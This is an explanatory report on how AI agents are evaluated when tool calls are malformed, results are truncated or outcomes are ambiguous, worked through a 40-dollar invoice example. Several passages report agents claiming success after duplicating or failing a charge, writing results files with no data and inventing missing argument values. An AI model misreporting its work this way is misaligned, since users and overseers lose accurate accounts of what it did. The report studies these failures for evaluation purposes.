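# Evaluating AI agents on malformed tool calls, oversized results and actions with unclear outcomes

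## How an agent acts through tools, and where a run can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to software through which it can act. The connection consists of tools: functions such as "charge this card", "search these records" or "send this email", which a developer describes to the model and which ordinary programs carry out at its request. Agents of this kind now write code, answer customers and operate web browsers, and the people who build them test them by running evaluations. In its simplest form, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an evaluation gives an AI system an input and then applies grading logic to the output. (Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude models.)

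Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they change things. A mistake can leave an error in a database, and every later step then builds on it. Tools can also be unreliable. Some of the model's requests break a tool's rules and can't be executed. Some results are far too long for the model to read in full. Sometimes a request, such as a payment, gets no response, and the agent's output doesn't show whether it went through. To test how an agent handles these conditions, an evaluator has to create them deliberately and then check what happened without relying on the agent's own account.

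### The agent loop

A model never runs anything on its own, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses. What it can do is write a *tool call*, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments, and leave the execution to other software. The software around the model that runs its tool calls, returns the results and manages what the model sees is the *harness*. One pass through the loop goes like this:

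1. The harness sends the model the user's instruction along with a description of each tool. The description includes a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool takes, their types and which of them are compulsory.
2. The model answers with a tool call. In Claude's format, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, the call has an identifier, a tool name and an input object holding the arguments.
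3. The harness, or the server behind the tool, checks the call against the schema. If the call passes, the service executes it and either changes its stored records or reads from them.
4. The harness returns the answer to the model as a *tool result*, labelled with the identifier of the call.
5. The model processes the conversation so far, now one result longer, and writes either another tool call or a closing message.

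OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, describes the same cycle. The identifier matches each result to its call, since one response may contain several calls. The loop normally ends when the model writes a closing message without making another call. It can also end because the response reaches a length limit or the model refuses to continue. If either happens mid-task, the work is left unfinished.

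The model receives a tool's description before the call and the result afterwards, but never the tool's code. During a run, it can learn about the state of an external system, such as a billing database, only from tool results or the user. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires servers to validate all inputs and advises the calling software to set timeouts. After a timeout, the caller stops waiting, but this does not by itself stop whatever the service has begun.

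Some tools run outside the developer's control. Anthropic, for instance, runs web search on its own servers, and the loop may go through several rounds there before the developer sees a response. Evaluators who want to interfere with individual calls or log what each one did will therefore usually prefer tools that run in software they control.

### One clean run

Suppose a company asks an agent to charge a customer 40 dollars, once, for an invoice and then email the customer a receipt. The agent has one tool that creates charges, one that lists them and one that sends email. The first two use a billing service, which keeps a table of charges, and the third uses a mail service, which keeps a folder of sent messages. Neither the table nor the folder contains anything about this invoice yet.

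The model writes a call to the charging tool with the customer's number, the invoice number and the amount, 40. The harness confirms that every required argument is present and passes the call on. The billing service charges the card, adds a row to its table and returns a success message with a charge number. After the harness returns this result to the model, the model writes a second call, to the email tool, with the customer's address and a short message containing the amount and charge number. The mail service sends the message, files a copy and returns "sent". The model then reports to the user that it has charged the customer and emailed the receipt.

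Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a test environment called LIMBO. One of its tasks is close to this example, with the agent billing two or three customers for an invoice and notifying the finance department. In LIMBO's simulated services, a charge can be refunded and the list of charges is always up to date, but an email cannot be recalled. A search of the sent folder may also miss a message for two minutes after it is sent, so even an agent that checks its work carefully can get a misleading answer about the receipt.

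In the clean run, the agent's requests, the services' actions, the tool results and the agent's report to the user all match. In each of the failures below, at least two of these differ.

### Where the run can break

A run may go wrong at the request. The model might leave out the invoice number, write "forty dollars" where the schema demands a number, or name a charging tool that does not exist. Such a call is *malformed*, meaning that the harness or the service cannot execute it as written. The customer's card is not charged, and the main question is how the agent responds to the error message. Sometimes there is no error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, observed that one model, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote tool-call syntax in its ordinary message text, where no software would execute it.

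A sensible agent might first list the customer's earlier charges to check whether a colleague has already billed the invoice. For a busy account, that list could run to thousands of rows. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so harnesses cut long results, which is called *truncation*. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, limits each tool result to 25,000 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of one), according to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*. If the row for this invoice is beyond the cut, the agent will find no charge and may well bill the customer a second time.

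Even when the call is correct, the harness may wait for a reply and return only a timeout message to the model. The billing service may never have received the request, or it may have charged the card and the reply was lost. It may also still be working, in which case the charge will go through a minute later. Li made the timeout message identical in all these cases, so an agent cannot tell from the message which one occurred. Repeating the call may charge the customer twice, for a total of 80 dollars, while giving up may mean the company never receives the 40 dollars it is owed. A call has an *ambiguous outcome* when the response is consistent both with the action having happened and with it not having happened.

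The last place a run can go wrong is the agent's final message, which may report one charge and one receipt when the billing table holds no charge, or two. In Li's experiments, agents reported success in 90 percent of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect. Such reports need not be deceitful, because an agent that repeats a timed-out charge and gets a success message the second time sees one confirmation and no sign that the first charge went through. One failure can also lead to another. For example, after a timeout, an agent may list the charges, miss the relevant row because the output was truncated, charge again, and report a single payment.

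### Transcript, end state and effect ledger

Anthropic's guide to evaluations distinguishes a run's *transcript* from its outcome. The transcript is the full record of the run, including messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the final state of the environment. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the environment's SQL database. To avoid ambiguity, this report calls that final state the *end state*, meaning what the environment's databases, files and applications contain when the run is over, and uses "outcome" for what a single action did.

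A *grader* is the logic that scores some aspect of a run. It may be code, a second language model or a person. For the invoice, a few lines of code would be enough to count the 40-dollar charges against this invoice number and the receipts sent to the customer's address. A grader that checked only the closing message would give full marks to an agent that confidently reported success without having done anything.

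Reading the tool calls as well is a clear improvement, but Kraishan goes too far in calling the tool-call log, rather than the prose around it, the record of what an agent did. The log contains only requests and replies. In one of Li's fault conditions, the network delivers a single request twice and the service executes it twice, but the agent receives one ordinary success message. The log therefore shows one successful call even though the customer has paid twice.

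Grading by the end state can miss errors too. If the agent charges the customer twice, discovers the mistake and refunds one payment, a grader that counts the charges still standing will count one and pass the run, although the customer's bank statement will show both payments and perhaps an overdraft fee. If the agent sends a duplicate email, it can't take it back. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) gives this reason for checking the history of effects as well as the final state: a final state can look correct even when the agent has taken an extra irreversible action.

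Such a history is called an *effect ledger*. It records every change that the services executed, including changes that the agent later undid, and it is hidden from the agent. The table below follows the charge through four runs. The agent ends each run with the same sentence, "I have charged the customer 40 dollars and emailed the receipt."

| What happened | Tool calls and results in the transcript | Charges standing at the end | Charges in the effect ledger |
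|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | One charge, success | 1 | 1 |
| The service rejects the call and the agent claims success anyway | One charge, error | 0 | 0 |
| The network delivers the request twice | One charge, success | 2 | 2 |
| The agent charges twice and refunds one payment | Two charges and a refund, all successful | 1 | 2 |

These runs can't be told apart by their closing messages. The first and third also look the same in the transcript, and the first and fourth have the same number of standing charges. The clean run differs from all the others only in the last column.

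Li turns this into two scores. For each effect the task requires, let *x* be the number of times the services executed it during the run, and ℓ the number of those executions still in effect at the end. The task succeeds if every ℓ reaches its required count and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. *Exactly-once success* also requires that no *x* exceed its required count. For the refunded double charge, *x* is 2 and ℓ is 1, so the run succeeds on the first score and fails on the second.

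Grading with a ledger penalizes an agent only when the services execute something the task did not call for. The agent may list the charges five times, or ask a human first, without penalty. This is consistent with Anthropic's advice against grading agents on a fixed sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee.

### Why the tools have to fail

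Suppose one agent repeats every call that times out, while another first lists the charges and repeats the call only if the invoice is missing. In an environment where no call times out, the two can produce identical runs and will earn identical scores, and adding more tasks of the same sort would not separate them. Kraishan complains that benchmarks usually measure whether an agent reaches its goal while the tools work, whereas, in deployment, services time out, endpoints disappear, parameters change names and caches return stale values.

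A benchmark with working tools will still capture some recovery behaviour by accident, because models write malformed calls without any help, and even Kraishan's fault-free runs contained genuine errors, such as messages about authentication or an insufficient balance. But the evaluator can't control when or how often these accidents happen, and a simulated service that always answers can't test how an agent handles a lost reply. Evaluators who introduce tool faults also need to change the scoring. Li points out that earlier studies of recovery scored it by task success, so a duplicate action did not lower the agent's score.

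*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a chosen failure at a chosen point in a run. *SSCBench* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the evaluator selects a task and an agent, intervenes at one of the agent's tool interactions, records the run that follows, and derives a result such as task success or recovery. The evaluator also needs a clean run, without an injected fault, for comparison. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a suite of 30 tasks, each run once clean and then once with each compatible fault. The nine fault types include timeouts, locked databases and refused permissions.

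Fault injection comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with machines that must keep working when parts of them fail. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes how engineers forced false signals onto the pins of chips, exposed processors to heavy-ion radiation and used software to flip bits in memory. They did so because it is very hard to recreate a failure of a large system after the fact. The parts of the experimental set-up that the article lists carry over to agents with little change. The agent is the target system, the tasks are its workload, a layer around the tools injects the faults, and the transcript and the ledger collect the data. The article also warns that fault injection does not yield figures such as the mean time between failures. Similarly, finding that an agent double-charges in a fifth of injected timeouts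 does not show how often timeouts occur in practice, and a company that wants to estimate its losses needs to get that rate from its own logs.

Internet companies later took the practice into live systems. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a Netflix program called Chaos Monkey. During working hours, when engineers could respond, it shut down randomly chosen machines that hosted the company's services. Other exercises made requests between services fail, which is similar to an agent's tool call timing out. Basiri and colleagues argue against testing only the "happy path", in which no input causes an error, partly because in a study they cite, 92 percent of catastrophic system failures resulted from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors.

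Basiri and colleagues insist on experimenting in production, because no test environment reproduces the real one completely. Evaluators of agents have good reason not to, since an injected fault that leads to a second charge would take $40 from a real customer. LIMBO, for example, is a simulation that Li can reset after every run. Evaluators can also measure an agent's awareness of a failure, which the older tradition did not measure. Kraishan notes that conventional software has no such awareness, and that an agent has it only in the limited sense that its output includes an interpretation of the situation. An evaluator can compare that interpretation with the ledger.

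## Malformed calls and how agents respond to errors

A call is malformed if the harness or the service cannot execute it as written. A useful test is whether editing the call would make it work. For example, a charge without an invoice number is malformed because adding the number fixes it, but a correct charge to an expired card is not, because the bank would decline it however the request was worded.

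Some calls are hard to classify as malformed or well formed. If the model writes the amount as the text "40" instead of the number 40, a strict service rejects the call, while a lenient one converts the text and charges the card, so the same call is malformed for one tool and valid for another. An invoice number that has the right number of digits but matches no invoice passes the schema check and fails only when the billing service looks it up. The call still counts as malformed, because a different number would make it work. But a call that charges 400 dollars instead of the 40 owed is well formed, and the service executes it.

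### Where malformed calls come from

The model is the most obvious source of errors. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how well models critique their own tool-calling errors, separates the errors that models cause from those that the environment causes. A model may pick an unsuitable tool, call one that does not exist, leave out or misname an argument, or supply a wrong value. Environment errors come from unstable services.

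A tool's rules can also change. If the billing provider renames the argument `invoice_id` to `invoice_ref` and nobody updates the description that the model receives, the model will follow the outdated description exactly and the service will reject the call. Kraishan calls this *schema drift*.

Errors can also come from the user's data. The user may have copied the invoice number with a digit missing, and the model passes it on unchanged. It can be worse if the user gives no number. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a benchmark called NoisyToolBench, in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing arguments instead of asking for them. If an invented invoice number happened to match a real invoice, the call would be valid and the company would record the payment against the wrong invoice.

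Evaluators need to separate these sources, or they will blame the model for mistakes it did not make. They can check each rejected call against the tool description the model received during the run. If the call follows that description, the rules have changed. If the rejected value appears word for word in the user's message, the user supplied it.

### Seven types of error on the invoice task

Kokane, Zhu and colleagues published an early classification of tool-use errors in *ToolScan* (2024). They complained that benchmarks typically reported a success rate without explaining the failures, and they built test queries for seven error patterns. Even the most prominent models of the time made these errors. Those models are long out of date, but the classification is still useful. The table below applies each of the seven types, as listed by Albayaydh and colleagues, to the invoice.

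| Error type | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too few calls | The agent charges the card and never emails the receipt | The charge goes through, and the task is half done |
| Wrong argument value | The amount is 400, or the invoice does not exist | The 400 dollars go through; the service rejects the unknown invoice |
| Wrong argument name | The call has `invoice_no` where the schema has `invoice_id` | The service rejects the call |
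| Wrong argument type | The amount is "forty dollars" | The service rejects the call |
| Repeated call | The agent sends the same charge twice | Both go through, and the customer pays 80 dollars |
| Invented function name | The agent calls `bill_customer`, but the tool is `create_charge` | The harness finds no such tool |
| Invalid format | The arguments lack a closing bracket | The harness cannot parse the call |

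Only some of these mistakes are malformed calls. A missing receipt or a repeated charge involves only valid calls, and a call with a wrong value may or may not be executable. The wrong amount and the repeated charge both overcharge the customer without producing an error message, whereas a rejected call leaves the billing table unchanged. Counting rejected calls therefore measures how well a model follows a schema but misses the most expensive mistakes.

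### What the harness does with a bad call

When a model writes a malformed call, the harness can end the run, repair the call without telling the model, or return an error message and let the model try again. The evaluator's choice determines what the evaluation measures.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that span 32 applications and take around 20 turns on average. Its harness is based on an early version of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents. By default, the SDK's loop stopped as soon as a model called a tool that did not exist or a tool returned an error. Li, Zhao and colleagues changed the loop to return the error to the model and continue the run. Under the default, a model that mistyped one tool name would have scored zero on that task, even if it could have corrected the mistake on the next turn.

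With the change in place, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation across models between success rate and the frequency of errors during tool execution. They suggest that error messages may help a model work out how a tool behaves. Invented tool names seemed more harmful, but the leading models produced few of them. However, most models succeeded less often in their runs with errors than in their runs without them, and GPT-5 showed the largest drop. The errors may not have caused the failures, since a hard task gives a model more opportunities both to write a bad call and to fail for other reasons.

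Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, discovered by accident how much silent repair can matter. The template for one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, showed an example tool call in doubled braces, and the model copied the braces. The researchers' own inference engine (the program that runs a model and passes on its output) recognised no tool calls in 1,734 replies, while another engine, llama.cpp, had a more forgiving parser and recovered the calls. The model therefore looked either incapable of calling tools or perfectly able to, depending on the parser. The researchers repaired their parser and ran the model again.

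The opposite happened with Llama-3.1-8B. The engine llama.cpp could not parse some of its calls, and two other widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, rejected conversation histories that contained several calls at once. On a 0-to-1 scale of agreement with the correct end state, the model scored between 0.34 and 0.41 in those three engines and between 0.81 and 0.85 in the authors' own. One set of working folders had names in Korean script, and in many runs tool calls from the model Qwen3-32B broke off at the first Korean character. This stopped when the authors switched to Latin names.

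Stronger models can have such problems too. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among others, in two harnesses each. They score an invalid tool call as a failure and never automatically retry an action that changes something. In a control experiment with 99 scenarios, Claude Opus 5 had to decide whether a proposed action was permissible. In Inspect, a general-purpose harness, it produced 5 invalid outputs when it was given the evidence and 24 when it had to retrieve the evidence with tools. Its accuracy was 22.2 percentage points lower when it had to retrieve the evidence. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, the accuracy gap was only 5.1 points. Lin and colleagues caution against attributing such gaps to reasoning alone, since output format contributes to them.

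A malformed call may also not appear in the harness's log. In Kraishan's experiments, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool-call syntax in its message text in 1.8 turns per trial on average. The harness ended the agent's turn after any reply without a proper tool call, so the model received the next user message and no error that it could have corrected. On the invoice task, the user would see something that looked like a charge while the billing table stayed empty. To catch this, an evaluator has to search the messages for call syntax as well as read the list of calls.

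For every action that a task requires, an evaluator should log four things:

- *First-attempt validity* is whether the model's first call for the action could be executed as written. The evaluator should judge this on the model's raw output, before the harness repairs anything.
- *Repair* covers whether a valid call eventually followed, how many attempts it took, and whether the model or the harness made the correction.
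- *Wasted calls* are calls that could not have helped, such as an identical request after the service has refused permission.
- The *final result* is the end state together with the effect ledger.

A single score can't show both whether an agent writes valid calls and whether it completes the task correctly. One agent might omit the invoice number, read the error message, add the number and charge the customer once. Another might write a valid call on the first attempt but charge the wrong amount, 400 dollars. The second agent does better on first-attempt validity and needs no repair, but the wrong charge makes it unsuitable for deployment.

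### Which error calls for which response

After the model receives an error, the best next step depends on the kind of error. Woo and colleagues distinguish four kinds, shown here with examples from the billing service.

| Kind of error | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | "Too many requests, try again shortly" | Repeat the same call, if repetition is safe |
| Fixable | "`invoice_id` must not be empty" | Call again with the corrected argument |
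| Unrecoverable | "This account may not create charges" | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | "Customer not found" | Depends on the context |

Most malformed calls lead to fixable errors, but "customer not found" is harder to handle because it can have different causes. The agent may have mistyped the customer's number, in which case it should look the number up and try again. Or the customer may never have had an account, in which case it should ask the user. Woo and colleagues give missing files and failed shell commands as examples of this kind of error.

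An *ambiguous error* in this sense is different from an ambiguous outcome. A "customer not found" error means that no charge took place and leaves only the next step uncertain, whereas a timeout leaves it unclear whether the charge went through. Woo and colleagues' software treats many timeouts as transient, which is reasonable for the read-only tools in their controlled experiments, but they acknowledge that a write may still have succeeded after a timeout. Their advice to repeat the call should therefore not be applied to a timed-out charge.

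### The same error in a different place

A developer might expect a model's response to depend on the wording of the error message. Woo and colleagues tested whether it also depends on where the message appears in the conversation. They ran 13 open models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, under five conditions:

| Condition | Failed call and its error message | What the software adds |
|---|---|---|
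| C0 | Kept | Nothing |
| C1 | Kept | A sentence of guidance at the end of the tool result |
| C2 | Removed | A note on the failure, with guidance, usually at the end of the last user message |
| C3 | Kept | The same note and guidance, in a user message after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | The same note and guidance, in a new user message |

The note repeats the call, its arguments and the error text. The guidance is a fixed sentence for each kind of error. For example, it may tell the model that the failure is temporary and that repeating the same call should succeed. The experiments therefore measure how well models follow advice placed in different positions, and only C0 shows what they do without help.

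The first study used 60 invented scenarios with six read-only tools, such as a flight-status lookup. Each scenario appeared with a transient, a fixable and an unrecoverable error. These are the percentages of correct next actions under C0:

| Model | Repeats after a transient error | Corrects a fixable error | Stops after an unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 48 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 2 | 100 |
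| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 80 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 13 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 | 38 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 98 | 2 |

Five models stopped every time they should have, but one of them, Qwen3-8B, hardly ever called again when a second call would have worked. Llama-3.1-8B called again almost regardless of the error. These models seem to have mostly followed a habit of stopping or carrying on, which happened to be right for one kind of error, rather than judging each error. Llama would therefore rank first in a test containing only rate limits and last in one containing only refused permissions.

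Moving the error from the tool result to a note made almost every model repeat and correct its calls properly. Without guidance, the note also made some models call again when they should have stopped. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct stopping, for example, fell from 100 to 30 percent. Adding guidance to the note solved this for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which never stopped under C2. A blunter instruction forbidding any further tool call also failed in all 60 cases, but the model stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user message was placed after the failed exchange instead.

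That result led to C3, which the second study tested on fresh scenarios with all 13 models. C3 beat C2 by 3.9 points among the seven smaller models and 5.3 points among the six larger ones. Two Llama models account for nearly all of this gain. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95 percent of cases under C0, 2 percent under C2 and 100 percent under C3, so C3 fixed a problem that the C2 rewrite had introduced.

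Another experiment injected errors at 30 points taken from six real sessions of a programming agent and tested one model from each size group. C3 raised the share of correct actions by 34.4 percentage points over C0 for both models, but with C3 they still took the correct action in only 55.6 and 57.8 percent of cases. The same kind of intervention had brought the share close to 100 percent in short invented conversations, so evaluators should be wary of drawing conclusions about long agent runs from such conversations.

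In a third study, Woo and colleagues built C3 into their inference engine as a layer that had to detect and classify errors itself. They tested it on ToolMaze, a 2026 benchmark in which tools fail temporarily or permanently. When tools failed, the layer raised the pass rate by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Almost all of the smaller models' gain came from temporary failures, where their pass rate rose from 2.7 to 28.3 percent. When no tool failed, the layer made no detectable difference.

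In ToolMaze, though, a run with a permanent failure passes if the model reaches the failing tool and then calls no other tool. An agent that found the billing service permanently unavailable and stopped would pass, whether or not it gave the user a clear explanation, and an agent that found a legitimate second way to bill the customer would fail. The layer gave correct guidance for only 29.8 percent of ToolMaze's error messages and none for most of the rest. With guidance based on the exact fault injected, the pass rate was 17 to 19 points higher than with the layer. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in identifying the kind of error, which the software that runs the tool is often in a better position to do than the model.

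The layer's clearest practical benefit appeared in a small test where a programming agent, Qwen Code, had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the layer, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, Qwen3-8B wrote a results file in a third of its runs and Qwen3-32B in half, although neither had any data. On the invoice task, this would be like writing a receipt for a charge that the billing service had refused. Six tasks and two models are too few to estimate how common such false results are, and all three studies used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

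### When a tool returns a wrong value without an error

Every failure in the experiments above came with an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan's study from October 2026, also includes a fault that has none. It uses 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a long-running benchmark whose simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel-booking services run as ordinary Python programs. In each faulty run, one of four things went wrong:

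- In a timeout, the call returned a timeout error.
- With a missing tool, the harness removed a tool and reported it as unavailable.
- With schema drift, the tool rejected an argument as unknown, as if someone had renamed it.
- With silent corruption, the call succeeded but the result was wrong. A number might be off by 20 to 60 percent, or a list might lack an item.

Kraishan compared three pairs of models, one each from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which generates a long working-out before it answers, and an ordinary "instruct" model. Each model ran every task twice under each fault and twice without one, for 240 trials per model. The Claude pair repeated all its trials with an extra line in the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never fired, usually because the agent never called the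 affected tool.

A separate language model measured detection by reading one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and judging whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether the run contained a fault. Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials, and wrong values in 58.8 percent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8 percent may reflect a general tendency to express doubts.

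Kraishan measures recovery by comparing the end state of a faulty run with that of a clean run by the same model on the same task. If *r* is the number of recorded fields in the clean end state, and *m* is the number that have the same value after the faulty run, then agreement is *m*/*r*, and the run counts as recovered only if *m* = *r*. This test is strict, because if the recorded fields include the text of sent emails, a slightly reworded receipt is enough to break the match. As a baseline, two clean runs of the same model and task matched completely in only 63.3 percent of cases, ranging from 84.4 percent for the Claude instruct model to 41.7 percent for three of the others.

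| Condition | Runs matching a clean run (percent) | Extra steps compared with clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3 | about 0 |
| Timeout | 59.6 | 0.53 |
| Schema drift | 59.2 | 1.85 |
| Silent corruption | 60.4 | 0.56 |
| Missing tool | 39.9 | 1.47 |

Against the proper baseline, the loss from a timeout is under four points, which is within the normal variation between runs. An evaluator who expected every run to match would instead conclude that a timeout ruins 40 percent of runs. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because an agent that correctly stops and tells the user when no other tool can do the job is counted as not having recovered.

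These baselines also help explain a null result. Woo and colleagues ran their recovery layer on the same 24 tasks, which they call Loud/Quiet, and agreement with the correct end state changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones, neither distinguishable from zero. They point out that correcting a single step may not change the end state of a long task. If timeouts and renamed arguments do as little damage to their models as to Kraishan's, the layer also had little to repair. Their scheme treats the missing tool, which does the most damage, as an ambiguous error and provides no guidance for it.

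Corruption does less harm by this measure than one might expect, but the measure covers only what the agent changed. If an agent reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user, the measure misses the error because every database is still correct. After faults of all kinds, agents also tended to return to the same tool, and they called it at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of trials. They nearly always changed the arguments between calls, and strictly identical repeats occurred in less than 2 percent of trials.

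Kraishan found that reasoning models treated results as a problem 9.3 points less often than their instruct counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery did not differ reliably between the two groups. The gap in detecting problems was largest for Qwen3, and for Claude it depended on the choice of statistical model.

The extra prompt line told the Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. It had no measurable effect. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. Kraishan contrasts this with a 2024 experiment in which a short warning helped models spot a faulty calculator. Those models were asked to judge one output at a time, whereas Kraishan's agents were working through a longer task.

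### Do agents respond to the error or to the content?

Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel and not to the content a tool returns. The best evidence is that the three faults with an error message had almost identical detection rates, between 91.2 and 91.6 percent, although they call for different responses. Timeouts and corrupted values also occurred at the same typical point in a run, so timing does not explain the 33-point gap between their detection rates. Woo and colleagues' results under C0 are consistent with this conclusion and extend it, since most of their models reacted to an error but did not adapt well to the kind of error.

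The claim is too strong if taken literally. Agents reported a problem 32 points more often when a value was corrupted than when it was correct, and explicit errors produced an increase of 64.5 points. Corrupted content alone had about half the effect of an error message.

It is also unclear how many of the corrupted values an agent could have detected. An agent that knows an invoice is for 40 dollars has reason to suspect an error if the billing service returns 55. But if the service returns a list of past charges with one row missing, as can also happen when a result is truncated, the agent cannot tell from the list that the row is missing. Kraishan's 58.8 percent covers both kinds of corruption, so it may understate how well agents respond to corruption they can detect.

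Kraishan checked the judge's coding of detection against 92 trials that a human had also coded. The two agreed on 85.9 percent, with a kappa of .69 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). Random mistakes at that rate would make a 33-point difference less clear but would not create it. However, the judge could read the tool result, including any error message, so its mistakes may not have been random. It might have been more likely to class a vague reply as a reaction when the error was obvious.

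A bigger problem is that an agent that notices a wrong value but doesn't mention it is counted as having missed it. This could explain the finding on reasoning models. If they check results in their reasoning but leave the checks out of their messages, they will appear to detect fewer wrong values while changing course more often, which is the pattern in the data. An evaluator could test this by scoring what agents do next, such as whether they query the value again, instead of what they write.

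The limit of 15 tool calls per trial matters less for this question. It ended 27 percent of trials, including 23.2 percent of the clean ones. It mainly affects recovery, since an agent that needed a sixteenth call to finish could not make it.

None of Kraishan's six models was among the strongest by late 2026, so the exact rates should not be applied to current systems. *From Evidence to Action* is newer, but it tests whether agents with working tools gather enough information before they act. In single-action episodes where the agent acted, Claude Opus 5 did so before completing the required checks 38.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.8 percent, each in its own company's harness. When they completed the checks first, they almost always succeeded.

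In a smaller experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, Lin and colleagues also manipulated the evidence itself. When they made one decisive record unavailable, the agents still went ahead in about half of the episodes, and in nearly all of those they had called the tool that should have supplied the record. A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference, much like Kraishan's extra prompt line. When the researchers altered a record so that it contradicted a condition for acting, the agents became 54.5 to 70 points less likely to act. So these agents did respond to the content of records, and more strongly to contradictory evidence than to missing evidence. On the invoice task, a list showing the invoice as already paid would probably prevent a second charge, but a list missing that row probably would not.

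## Results too large to show in full

Suppose the user in the invoice task asks the agent to charge the customer 40 dollars for their one unpaid invoice, but doesn't give the invoice number. The customer has 400 invoices, and the harness passes on at most 6,000 characters of any tool result. If the unpaid invoice is beyond that limit, the agent will see only paid invoices and may report that the customer owes nothing.

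### Three reasons for missing a fact

An agent can overlook the unpaid invoice for three different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

- In a *dense result*, the model receives everything, but the fact it needs is hard to find among the rest. A correct agent narrows the query, for instance by asking only for unpaid invoices, or runs a short program over the result.
- In an *announced cut*, the harness or the tool removes part of the result and adds an accurate notice that something is missing. A correct agent narrows the query, fetches the next page or reads a saved copy of the full output. If the tools allow none of these, it reports that its answer covers only part of the list.
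- In a *silent cut*, part of the result is missing and nothing in the text states this. A correct agent can compare the rows with a total from elsewhere, such as the customer's balance, and can limit its claims to the invoices it received. Without any such clue, it cannot know that rows are missing. It would have found the unpaid invoice only by filtering the list from the start.

Many tools return JSON, a text format in which brackets mark where each list and record ends. Cutting a JSON result in the middle leaves brackets unclosed, and an attentive agent could infer that text is missing. This is still a silent cut, because an unclosed bracket doesn't show how much is missing or how to retrieve it. But evaluators should log it separately from a cut that leaves a list that looks complete.

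A notice can also be false. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes two tools with false notices in a production system that searches an archive. One searched at most the first million characters of each field, but when it found nothing, its output read "Searched the FULL text". The other reported "Found 10 document(s)" when ten was the most it could return. Both outputs hide a cut, which is worse than giving no notice because it gives the agent a reason to stop looking.

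A tool may cut a result short before the harness applies its own limit. In an example from *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (Bai, Wang and Zhang, 2026), an agent had to find a paper by someone at a particular university. When it requested a list of the university's researchers, the tool returned 20 of the 66, and the agent never found the right paper.

### Five ways to shorten a result

Assume that each invoice takes up 60 characters, so that the whole list has 24,000 and the limit leaves room for 100 invoices. The unpaid one is number 287. What the model receives then depends on the rule that the harness applies:

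| Rule | What the model receives | Where invoice 287 is |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the beginning | Invoices 1 to 100, with the closing bracket missing | Gone |
| Keep the beginning and the end | Invoices 1 to 50 and 351 to 400 | Gone |
| Keep whole records | Invoices 1 to 98 and a notice that there are 400 | Missing, but the agent knows that the list is incomplete |
| Save the output to a file | A short preview, the full size and the file's location | In the file, one search away |
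| Divide the output into pages | Invoices 1 to 100, marked as page 1 of 4 | On page 3 |

Keeping only the beginning of a result is the simplest rule to program, but tools usually return data in the same order, so the same kind of data is usually lost each time. If the billing service lists the newest invoices first, the harness will always drop an old overdue invoice. A result may also contain several lists. If a customer's record lists invoices before charges, a cut partway through the invoices removes every charge.

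Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found this pattern in their own harness. They replayed its rule, which has a limit of 6,000 characters, on a 33,370-character listing from a production system. The model would have received 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second.

Keeping only the beginning and end of an oversized result works well for a program's log, where the error is often at the end, but poorly for a list of invoices, where the middle matters as much as either end.

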